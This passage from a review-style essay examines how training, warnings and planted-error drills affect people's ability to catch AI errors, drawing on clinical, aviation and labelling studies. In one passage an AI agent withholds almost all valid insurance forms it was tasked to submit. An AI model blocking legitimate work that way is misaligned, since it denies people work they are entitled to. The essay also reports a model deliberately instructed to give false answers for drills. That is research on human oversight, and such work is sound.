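After training on AI failures, people may reject more wrong advice because they recognize it better or because they have become more suspicious of all advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, two common measures in research on AI advice, do not reveal a shift in how much evidence people demand before they decide.

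### Separating skill from suspicion

Let H be the share of wrong advice that a person rejects, and F the share of right advice that she rejects. Her sensitivity, d′, and her criterion, c, are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who rejects right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. Their criterion falls as they reject more advice of both kinds.

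Suppose a radiologist rejects 40% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice before training, and 60% and 22% after it. Her sensitivity (d′) stays near 1.03, while her response criterion (c) falls from 0.77 to 0.26. She catches 50% more errors but is no better at telling wrong advice from right.

The table compares this outcome with two others in which she also ends up rejecting 60% of the errors she studied.

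| What changed | Taught errors rejected | Untaught errors rejected | Right advice rejected | d′, taught errors | d′, untaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 40% | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| She is more suspicious | 60% | 60% | 22% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| She knows a pattern | 60% | 40% | 10% | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| She checks better | 60% | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 1.53 |

An experiment that tested her only on wrong advice could not distinguish suspicion from better checking.

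Both formulas also need a reasonable number of errors per person, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add half an error to the number caught and one to the number presented. In the Berlin experiment on missed alarms, each student saw only one wrong diagnosis. With the correction, a student who rejected it would have an H of 75% and one who accepted it an H of 25%, whatever their real ability. Experiments like this can compare groups, but they provide little information about any one person's sensitivity.

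### What extra suspicion costs

Extra suspicion should help against failures of every type, but it also leads people to reject more right advice. If a chest X-ray tool is wrong on 12% of films, the more suspicious radiologist in the table catches 24 more errors per 1,000 films and rejects right advice on 106 more. The extra suspicion is worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice does more than 4.4 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. A missed cancer could well be that much more harmful than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

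There is a general rule for where the threshold should be. A person should reject advice when what she sees is at least β\* times as likely if the advice is wrong as it is if the advice is right, where

β\* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [cost of rejecting right advice / cost of accepting wrong advice]

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses a version of this formula to define over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. The first factor is 88/12, or about 7.3, for the X-ray tool, but 1 in a training session where half the advice is wrong. A trainee who adjusted to the session and kept the same threshold at work would reject correct advice far too readily.

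Many people already reject much of the AI advice they receive. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including four medical datasets on skin cancer and colonoscopy. When the AI contradicted people's own judgment, they rejected its advice 80% of the time when it was wrong and 66% of the time when it was right, which gives a d′ of only about 0.43.

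In these disagreements, the AI was right more often than the person. If training made people reject 90% of the wrong advice without improving their sensitivity, they would also reject about 80% of the right advice. Per 1,000 decisions, they would keep 13 more correct answers of their own but turn down 30 more corrections from the AI. Extra doubt might still help in two kinds of cases that this calculation leaves out: those where the person and the AI make the same mistake, and those where the person adopts the AI's answer without forming her own.

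Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which a person and the AI decide separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement, so nobody has to judge advice. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, so the procedure did better by accepting more right answers, while letting more of the AI's errors through. A hospital that mainly wanted to catch AI errors might therefore prefer giving people advice, even though it is less accurate overall.

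### Practice with an AI that is wrong half the time

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports one of the few experiments on error-exposure training that measure both kinds of rejection. In it, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. Participants gave an answer, then saw the AI's verdict with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and could change their answer. They judged ten reviews before the training and ten after, and the AI was right on eight of each ten.

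The training for 177 of the participants consisted of eight more reviews, and the AI was wrong on four of them. These participants corrected any highlighting that seemed misleading, said whether they thought the AI's verdict was right, and then learned the correct answer. The other 57 participants judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

Trained participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. Better recognition of errors would have led them to resist more of the wrong advice, but the share they resisted after a correct first answer fell from 64% to 61%. The share of right advice they rejected after a wrong first answer rose from 62% to 70%. The pattern was clearest among people who saw the AI's failures before its successes. Their rejection of right advice rose from 57% to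 71%, while their rejection of wrong advice rose only from 59% to 61%.

The fall in accuracy was the only overall change that was statistically significant. The 64% and 61% are rough because each set of ten reviews contained only two pieces of wrong advice. He et al. also found no significant difference between the trained groups and the untrained one in how their reliance changed. Tiredness could explain part of the decline, since the session took 51 minutes on average. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the training made people distrustful, but it gives no sign that the training helped them spot errors.

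A lesson in AI failure suited these participants poorly because they underestimated the AI. After the first ten reviews, they guessed that it had been right on 5.8 of them, when it had been right on 8, and they were less accurate than the AI throughout. He and colleagues set the error rate during practice at 50% to encourage a critical attitude and avoid revealing the AI's real accuracy. But in terms of the threshold formula, the odds that advice was right were 1 to 1 during practice and 4 to 1 in the test. NHS readers who train on a vendor's 100 cases face a milder form of this mismatch if the vendor adds errors to make the session instructive.

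### The number of errors and the kind

Seeing more failures makes people less willing to use an AI tool, even if the failures teach them nothing about where it goes wrong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. Depending on the participant, one, three or five attempts failed, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

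The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who took these error rates at face value and cared only about average winnings would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell, as they should have, but by less than a third as much as the error rates justified. Some caution was reasonable, since participants had to write their own instructions and could have expected to write them badly.

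The kind of error made little difference to how much people bid. Those who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people more because they are more surprising. On a separate questionnaire, easy-task failures did lower people's expectations of AI slightly more than hard-task failures did.

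A bid measures willingness to use the tool, which is closer to a criterion than to sensitivity. Participants may have learned which diagrams the tool failed on and bid low only for those, and averaging all their bids would hide this. The finding about numbers is more useful to a trainer, because adding failures to a course is likely to lower trainees' reliance on the system whether or not they learn to recognize any of them.

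### A warning that names no failure type

Experiments with warnings are the best evidence for a benefit that does not depend on the failure type, because a warning that AI can be wrong is not about any particular failure. But these experiments test a sentence or two of text rather than training.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments with an invented disease. Participants judged whether a patient was ill by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture of tissue. A supposed AI labelled each of 60 pictures "positive" or "negative". It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, all of which had the same mixture of cells. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

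In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, a second read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively, of the pictures on which the AI was wrong. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Afterwards the third group estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% when the true figure was about 17%, although it had followed wrong advice most often. Knowing roughly how often an AI is wrong evidently does not stop people from following its wrong advice.

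The second experiment, with 198 people, tested a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. People who read the warning misclassified about 17% of the pictures on which the AI gave wrong advice, compared with about 30% for people who did not read it. Both groups misclassified only 1% to 2% of the pictures on which the AI was right. By the formulas above, this looks like an increase in sensitivity, since people who read the warning rejected more wrong advice but hardly any more right advice.

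But the task was so easy that suspicion did no harm. A participant who doubted the AI could look at the picture and see which color was more common. In the third experiment, people who worked without AI made mistakes on only 4% of the pictures that the AI got wrong. A radiologist who doubts the software and looks for herself may be wrong, so the same amount of doubt would lead her to reject some of the software's correct answers.

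The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the second and added the group without AI. This time the warning made little difference while the AI was on. Warned participants misclassified 32% of the pictures with wrong advice, and unwarned participants 35%. Pooling the two experiments gives a reduction in errors of about nine percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven, so the warning probably helps, but perhaps only slightly.

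After the AI was switched off, warned participants made mistakes on 15% of the pictures the AI had previously got wrong, compared with 24% for unwarned participants and 6% for those who had never had AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. A significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups would have been stronger evidence, but there was none.

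### False positives and false negatives under a warning

In the second and third experiments, the AI's errors were false positives for half the participants and false negatives for the rest. Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between the two groups in how often people followed the wrong advice or in how much the warning helped. This is consistent with a warning protecting people regardless of the type of failure.

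In the second experiment, the warning cut mistakes from 35% to 15% when the AI gave false positives, but only from 24% to 19% when it gave false negatives. The difference between those reductions is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19, so it could be chance. The groups had about 50 people each, and their scores varied widely. The warning may have worked equally well against both kinds of error, or almost entirely against false positives.

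The two error types were also more alike than their names suggest. In each experiment the AI was wrong about the same mixture of cells, and the researchers produced the two types by swapping which color meant disease. In a false negative, participants saw a "negative" label on a picture they had to judge anyway. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about omission errors such as missed cancers, where there is no label to doubt.

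Another result counts against broad protection. The last 25 pictures included five of a new kind, with equal numbers of dark and light cells and so no right answer. In the second experiment, warned participants classified 59% of these in the direction of the AI's earlier errors, compared with 66% for unwarned participants, a difference well within chance. There is therefore no clear evidence that any effect of the warning on pictures like those the AI had got wrong extended to unfamiliar ones.

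### A short course that did improve recognition

Research on spotting AI-generated images shows that training can raise sensitivity. Trainees in these studies look for flaws in pictures and receive no advice, so the parallel with clinical AI is loose, but the risk of teaching mere suspicion is the same. One earlier course improved people's accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered their accuracy on real faces by 5 points. Several other courses also made people doubt real pictures more.

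Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated*, tested a 30-minute training session with 32 US government analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images before the session and 40 others after it. In the session, an expert pointed out flaws in 50 AI-generated images, such as malformed hands, waxy skin, garbled lettering and impossible shadows. The expert also pointed out flaws in 7 real photographs, such as marks left by file compression, so that analysts would learn not to treat every flaw as proof that an image was AI-generated.

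Sensitivity rose by 0.36, which would rarely happen by chance. The criterion also moved by 0.12 towards calling images fake, but that shift could easily be due to chance. The course, though built mostly on bad examples, therefore seems to have taught recognition more than distrust.

Kamali and colleagues credit the gain mainly to real photographs, on which they report an improvement of 14.2 percentage points. That figure appears to be a mistake. Half the analysts saw one set of images before the session and another after it, and the other half saw the sets in the opposite order. The regression term that the researchers read as the effect of training measures how much easier one set was than the other. Averaging the two halves gives a gain of about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 points on real ones. The sensitivity and criterion figures come from this kind of average, so the error does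 not affect them.

All 32 analysts took the course, so some of the gain could come from practice, although they apparently didn't learn the answers to the first 40 images. A bigger limit is that the images in the lesson and the test came from the same family of image generators. The analysts became better at finding the kinds of flaws the expert had shown them. Nobody tested them on images from a generator with different flaws, the equivalent of a new failure type.

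### Physicians with 20 hours of training

The trial of 44 physicians that Sánchez describes took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Their 20-hour course covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary reference works. The researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases for 22 randomly chosen physicians. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations.

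Three assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. About 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

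These averages cover all six cases, but only three had flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians given flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong, so they were vulnerable to it but did not follow it blindly.

The comparison may also overstate the harm. The control group had correct advice, so the gap reflects both being misled by wrong suggestions and missing out on right ones. A physician who ignored ChatGPT might also have scored below the control group. The trial would have needed a group without AI to measure the effect of wrong suggestions alone.

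Because the trial had no untrained group, it also can't show how much the course helped the physicians, if at all. The published scores do not include how often physicians rejected correct recommendations, so they don't show whether the course made physicians better at recognizing wrong recommendations or just more distrustful of all of them.

### The trial that nobody has run

No clinical trial appears to have trained readers on one type of AI error and tested them on another. The nearest studies lack at least one element needed for such a test. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, all readers trained on the same 100 cases, so there is no comparison group with different training.

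Evaluations of courses for doctors in training mostly rely on what participants say about themselves. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which medical residents compared a language model's answers about a fictional patient and learned a method for appraising them. The share of residents concerned about inaccurate AI rose from 69.8% to 88.6%, and the share confident in appraising its output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%. Suspicion could explain the greater concern and skill the greater confidence, but the workshop did not test whether residents caught more errors. The surveys were anonymous, with 53 responses before and 44 after, so some of the change may reflect differences in who answered.

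*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with practice diagnosing with a chatbot. It notes that little research has evaluated automation bias at this stage of training.

The missing trial could be fairly small. One group of radiologists could train on false marks and another on missed cancers. Both groups would then read 100 cases: 20 with false marks, 20 with missed cancers, and 60 where the AI was right (30 with marks and 30 without). If radiologists' true sensitivity varies with a standard deviation of 0.4, about 22 radiologists per group would be enough to detect a difference in d′ of 0.5, the size of the improvement in the table above. Detecting half that difference would take nearly 90 per group.

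However, the AI would be wrong in 40% of those cases, and radiologists who noticed might become more suspicious during the test itself. At a realistic error rate of 12%, each radiologist would have to read about 333 cases to encounter the same 40 errors.

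## Varied practice and repeated drills

Much of the training described so far shows people a few kinds of failure, each in much the same form, in a session where they expect failures. Airlines have long trained pilots for emergencies in a similar way. Research on pilots suggests that less predictable practice can carry over further, though the evidence is limited and comes from flying, not from judging advice.

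### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots, described as seasoned captains and first officers in Aviation Week's *NASA Tackles Memorized Pilot Training*. In a realistic simulator, the researchers first presented emergencies just as pilots practise them in training, and all 18 responded correctly. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in different circumstances, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Geven attributes this to ordinary drills, in which pilots know what is coming and so never practise recognizing an emergency in the many forms it can take.

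These emergencies were familiar types of failure in unfamiliar circumstances. A radiologist would face a similar change if software that mistook a nipple for a nodule in her training films, all of standing patients, made the same mistake on a bedside film of a patient lying down. If experienced pilots can fail when a familiar problem changes this little, trainees tested only on cases like the ones they were taught could score perfectly and still be unprepared.

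The experiment does not show that varied practice would have helped, because it had no comparison group of pilots trained differently. The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder for anyone to handle.

### Pilots who had to work out what was wrong

Researchers in the Netherlands later compared two kinds of practice. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type most of them hardly knew. When one engine loses power, the other pulls the aircraft to one side and makes it roll. The pilot can correct this with the rudder and the ailerons (the flaps that control roll), but these controls become less effective as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, they can no longer keep the aircraft level if the remaining engine is at full power.

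All the pilots practised 14 short flights, each with an engine or rudder failure, for a total of about half an hour. Ten of them knew before each flight what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated one kind of failure several times before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and learned what it was after the first flight of each pair. The researchers also mixed the kinds of failure for this second group and varied the timing, the wind, the visibility and the side on which the engine failed.

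In the main test, one engine slowly lost power during takeoff and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each problem separately, but none had practised landing with them. A pilot could land safely by keeping up speed, by descending more steeply with little throttle, or by reducing power on the good engine so that the two engines pulled more evenly.

An earlier test used a fault that neither group had practised. From takeoff, the airspeed display read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second.

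| Measure | Varied practice | Predictable practice | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engine and rudder failure** | | | |
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Yes |
| Throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% | Yes |
| Share of the final phase with throttles set to offset the failure | 46% | 18% | Yes |
| Ease of understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.10 | Yes |
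| Surprise, from 1 to 5 | 2.50 | 3.10 | Yes |
| Startle, from 1 to 5 | 2.10 | 2.65 | No |
| Time to name the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds | No |
| Time to name the rudder failure | 10.9 seconds | 24.1 seconds | No |
| **False airspeed display** | | | |
| Time to name the fault | 118 seconds | 136 seconds | No |

Varied practice greatly improved how pilots handled the aircraft, but there is no clear sign that it helped them identify what had failed. The two groups' times for the rudder failure differ widely, but they include only the pilots who named the failure correctly, five of ten in the varied group and seven of ten in the other.

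The airspeed test is the most relevant to AI errors, because a display that drifts away from the true speed is the closest thing in the experiment to wrong advice. The researchers included it to check that the two groups were equally good at dealing with surprises in general, and they expected no difference, but it also tests far transfer. Pilots could spot the error by comparing the displayed speed with the aircraft's angle, its response to the controls or its speed over the ground. Eighteen of the 19 pilots with usable results spotted the error, in about two minutes on average, and the varied group was not reliably faster. However, only nine pilots per group were compared, so the test could easily have missed a difference of less than about 45 seconds.

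### Making sense of a situation

The researchers' explanation is that varied practice forced pilots to make sense of each situation. A pilot who doesn't know in advance which engine will fail, or what to do about it, has to look for clues, form an idea of what is happening and test it, rather than just carry out a known response. She may then learn how thrust, speed and control affect each other, which she can use in a landing she has never practised.

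Some details fit this account. During practice, the varied group took longer to name the rudder failures, as one would expect if they were working out what had gone wrong. Three pilots from the predictable group seem to have learned a response without the principle behind it. When they lost control of the roll in the main test, they added throttle, which made the problem worse.

The difference in successful landings remained significant when the researchers excluded three pilots in the varied group who had lost control of the roll during practice. Those pilots may have learned directly from that how dangerous low speed was, which would be a simpler explanation for part of the result. It is hard to tell which part of the training worked, because the varied group had less advance information, more variation within each kind of failure and a more mixed order, and the experiment did not test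 these separately.

A trainer could apply the same approach to a chest X-ray tool. The session might mix false nodules caused by nipples, shoulder blades and blood vessels with real nodules in the same places. Readers would have to work out for themselves which of the tool's marks were wrong and why. They might learn that normal anatomy can cause false marks, and the real nodules should keep them from dismissing every mark near a nipple. Based on the evidence from the pilots, this lesson could help with other errors that follow the same principle, but there is no reason to expect it to help with different kinds of error.

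### When more variation did not help

More variation is not always better. *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability in the training* (Landman, Pennings and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment at TNO, a Dutch research organization, for the Dutch aviation authorities. Two of the researchers had also worked on the pilot experiment, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reissued the results. The 76 volunteers, who were not pilots, played a computer game at home in which they steered a spaceship around a fortress while dodging its missiles. Every 20 seconds a mine appeared, and they had to disarm it with a series of key presses that depended on its type.

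Everyone practised on the same number of mines of three main types. One group practised a single type per session, a second started that way and gradually moved on to mixtures, and a third had all three types mixed from the start. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a test with mixed types and another that added a new type, which looked like a familiar mine but needed one step fewer.

On the mixed test, people who had practised one type at a time made more first-step errors than either of the other groups. Landman and colleagues suggest that they had learned to carry out each procedure but had never had to choose between them. On the new mine, the group with the most variation made the most errors, significantly more than the group with the least. The group with the most variation may have concentrated on choosing the right procedure and paid less attention to how the signals on the screen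 related to each step.

The second result is much less secure than it sounds. To keep players looking at the screen, the researchers added a decoy mine that needed only the last step. The group with the least variation therefore spent three sessions switching between the decoy and the mine that the new one resembled, which was close to rehearsing the test. The overall difference between the groups was also barely significant (p = 0.049). Nearly everyone disarmed the new mine, and no group did so faster than the others.

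These differences were gone a week later. The type of practice may have only a brief effect, but the first round of tests also gave every group both repetitive and mixed practice, which may have erased the differences. The researchers also did not find that repetitive practice made people better at repetitive tasks, although they had expected it to.

For people who work with AI, recognizing that an output is wrong seems more like choosing a procedure than carrying one out. If so, too little variation is probably the more relevant danger. Landman and colleagues advise starting with repetition and adding variation later, and varying the features that people tend to confuse or overlook. The group that practised this way made fewer first-step errors than the repetitive group, but it did not clearly do best on any of the tests. For the X-ray tool, this would mean starting with a few plain examples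 of each error and then mixing them with correct marks that look similar. Varying the patient's name or the color of the software's outline would add nothing.

### What flying leaves out

In the main pilot test, the aircraft pulled to one side and became harder to control, and every pilot later reported noticing this. Their task was to understand the problem and cope with it. A radiologist who receives plausible but wrong advice may see no sign of a problem, and if she accepts the advice, nothing happens in the reading room to correct her. Training that improves how people respond after noticing a problem may therefore do little for those who miss it.

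Even in aviation, the idea of training for the unexpected is somewhat controversial, according to *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review funded by the FAA. Trainers cannot rehearse a threat that nobody has identified, and once pilots have rehearsed a threat, they fall back on that training when they respond to it. The review also cites a warning that people who cope well in one kind of situation do not always cope well in another.

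One answer is to teach a general procedure that does not depend on the threat. Hancock and colleagues describe a European project that taught 19 pilots to respond to any shock in three steps. They first relaxed physically, then said aloud what they could see, hear, feel and smell, and finally questioned how reliable their information and assumptions were. The last step is close to what a clinician should do with AI advice. The training seemed to help in the simulator, and the pilots said they planned to use the method, but at follow-up only a small percentage had used it when something unexpected happened at work. This may be because the course was short, their colleagues had not taken it, and the method was not part of standard procedure. The researchers recommended making it part of pilots' regular training.

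### Planting mistakes in everyday work

Besides giving refresher courses, organizations can help people maintain a habit of checking by testing them during their ordinary work. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organizations secretly put mistakes into the AI output that their staff receive. Staff pass if they reject the mistakes, and otherwise learn what they missed. The drills resemble the fake scam emails that many companies send to their employees.

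Investigators can alter the output by hand or instruct a language model to mislead. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to give a false answer with a short, convincing explanation. When they asked which heart condition would cause a particular heart sound, the model chose a narrowed valve instead of the correct answer, a hole between the heart's upper chambers. Without the instruction, it usually answered correctly.

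The main medical example is an AI system that drafts a doctor's replies to patients' emails. In perhaps one draft in a thousand, the system would include a small but important medical error. If the doctor tried to send that draft, the software would block it and show her the mistake.

The block is meant to protect patients, and doctors could also suspend the drills when an email was urgent. In a hospital where quiet periods alternate with emergencies, a manager could secretly choose times for drills when a mistake would do little harm. Hunter and colleagues think some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, are too dangerous for any live drill, and staff there should practise only in a separate training environment. People would probably be more alert in such an environment than at work, so the results would be less realistic.

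Drills can also do harm even when no patient is at risk. Staff may become anxious if they know that someone might trick them at any moment, or avoid the drills by using an unmonitored AI tool from the internet. They may also start to reject the AI's good advice. Hunter and colleagues recommend a conversation after each drill to explain its purpose and remind people that the AI is often useful. They suggest that staff who fail get a warning first and a course only if the problem continues.

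The scoring makes excessive suspicion more likely, because a doctor who rewrites every draft from scratch would pass every drill. To detect this, a hospital would also have to record how often she rejects correct drafts.

A failed drill does not always show over-reliance either. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. Even without AI, the readers in the mammography study missed some of the cancers that the software missed, so a reader who fails a drill based on such a cancer may have been unable to see it.

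If one draft in a thousand contains a planted mistake, drills also give only a rough estimate of any one doctor's catch rate. A doctor who handles 50 drafts a day, 220 days a year, will see about 11 planted mistakes. If she catches eight, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 39% and 94%. A department of 30 such doctors would see about 330 a year, enough to estimate its average catch rate to within about five percentage points.

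The drills would still remind people to check. A doctor whose software is nearly always right may see hundreds of good drafts in a row, with nothing to show her that checking is worthwhile. She may miss a real error and so learn nothing from it, but she always finds out about a planted one.

It is unknown whether such reminders work. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, a second would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice with one or two planted mistakes and feedback on how they handled them. The AI would also make some unplanned errors on the other questions. If the third group caught more of these than the second, the planted mistakes would have helped people catch unplanned errors. The researchers could then check whether the gain was limited to errors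 resembling the planted ones.

That check matters because a language model told to mislead may make different mistakes from one meant to answer correctly, and staff could learn to spot only the planted mistakes. Designers can cover failures of every function, as the Berlin researchers advise, and write new drills after a software update, but they still have to imagine each failure or find it in existing records.

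### A record of disagreements

Pesapane proposes that radiologists build such records by writing one line every time they overrule the AI or its output overrides their judgment. After a year, the list should show where the software fails in that department and on its patients, which he says no published validation study can do. The list could include failures that no trainer or manufacturer had thought of.

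When a reader and the AI disagree, however, the AI is not necessarily wrong, and in Berger and colleagues' datasets the person was wrong more often. Someone therefore has to add the outcome, from a biopsy or a later scan, to each line of the log. Without outcomes, readers might learn from the log to distrust the software in the cases where it detects more than they do.

A single reader would also be slow to collect the errors that matter most. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 40 of which show cancer, and the software misses six of those cancers. If she finds four of the six, her log gains four missed cancers a year, perhaps among hundreds of entries about harmless marks. Ten readers who pooled their logs would collect about 40 missed cancers a year, enough to notice if half of them came from one scanner. Each entry would need to record the scanner, the software version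 and the type of patient along with the disagreement.

The confirmed errors could then become the cases for the next training session or drill. Radiologists would practise on the software's real mistakes, and each round would include failures the previous one lacked. Pesapane's proposal comes from an opinion piece and has no data on whether radiologists would keep such a log or learn from it.

The log also leaves out the cases where automation bias does the most damage. A reader who looks at the software's output first, sees no marks and passes the mammogram as normal has no disagreement to record. If she forms her own opinion first, as Pesapane also advises, she will at least know when the software has changed her mind. But a cancer that she and the software both miss won't be in the log, and the hospital can add it only if it is later found.

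## Overseeing AI systems more capable than those in the training cases

Training on past failures may protect people less and less as AI systems improve. A radiologist's log, for example, records errors made by the software she uses now, but the software that replaces it will probably make fewer errors, and some of them will be different. According to this argument, developers fix the failures in the training cases, and new models arrive before trainers can rewrite their courses. The remaining errors are rarer and more scattered, and eventually overseers cannot recognize them without help. Good evidence supports some of these premises, but others are mostly conjecture.

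### Cases that go out of date

Developers fix many known failures, but old errors often survive an update, as Sheng and Lu found in school mathematics. A taught list of error patterns would have covered 37.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors but only 11.2% of GPT-4o's, perhaps partly because of the cut-off for including a pattern.

A failure pattern can also reverse. In *AutoOnboarder*, Arora and Liu (2026) tested AI agents that fill in forms asking a health insurer to approve genome sequencing. Some patient records contain an error that should make the agent stop and report a problem. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, agents working in a web browser recognized fewer than 0.5% of such errors and submitted the forms anyway. But when Arora and Liu ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on a harder version of the task, it withheld 38 of the 39 valid forms. They suspect that the provider had changed the model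 without announcing it, though the harder cases might also explain the difference. Staff trained on the earlier failures would have been watching for forms submitted despite errors, while the agent was withholding valid ones.

How fast courses go out of date depends on the product. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper published in May by the UK's AI Security Institute, cites failures of Claude Opus 4.7. By the end of July, Arora and Liu were using Opus 4.8. By contrast, Epic's sepsis model went four years between its first and second versions, which is plenty of time to rewrite a course.

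Even when there is time for training, nobody may provide it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Tesla's December 2023 recall of two million cars, carried out through a software update meant to keep drivers attentive. Drivers received an optional written summary but no training or certification.

### Rarer errors and less reason to look

Good evidence shows that people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added extra cases to the normal work of a 14-radiologist breast-screening practice, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists also read cases in a laboratory session where cancers were common. Radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. The settings differed in other ways too, but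 the same effect appears in other kinds of visual search.

The finding comes from rare cancers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) extends it to AI by inference, arguing that very accurate output can take more effort to check than less accurate output. That seems likely for errors a reader has to search for, but less certain for errors that stand out once the reader looks at them.

Accuracy also weakens the incentive to check. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers workers who label data with an AI assistant and can simply submit its answers. If the AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker who makes effort e catches a share q(e) of its errors, then

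chance of a wrong final answer = p × (1 − q(e))

Suppose a reviewer earns a dollar for each right answer, and careful checking catches half of the AI's errors. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a right answer by five percentage points, which is worth 5 cents to the reviewer. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking is worth only half a cent, so the employer would have to pay ten dollars per right answer to keep the same incentive. The paper proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

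This theorem is about paid labelers, whereas clinicians also check the AI's work because they care about patients and are answerable for mistakes. Reliance drills could help both groups, because a manager can keep planting the same number of mistakes however accurate the AI becomes.

### Whether the remaining errors are more scattered

Errors could become harder to teach if they stopped following patterns. The closest evidence comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who gave models the same questions many times, usually at least 30. They split a model's error into two parts:

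error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it picks the same wrong option every time. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Every model tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, made less consistent errors on questions that took longer reasoning. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

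Errors can be inconsistent across attempts without being scattered across failure types. A model might give a different wrong answer each time but still fail mainly on one kind of question, which a trainer could teach people to be wary of. The claim that better systems make more scattered errors is therefore still largely conjecture. Inconsistent errors are also easier for software to find, since running the model again may produce a different answer.

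### Training on human approval

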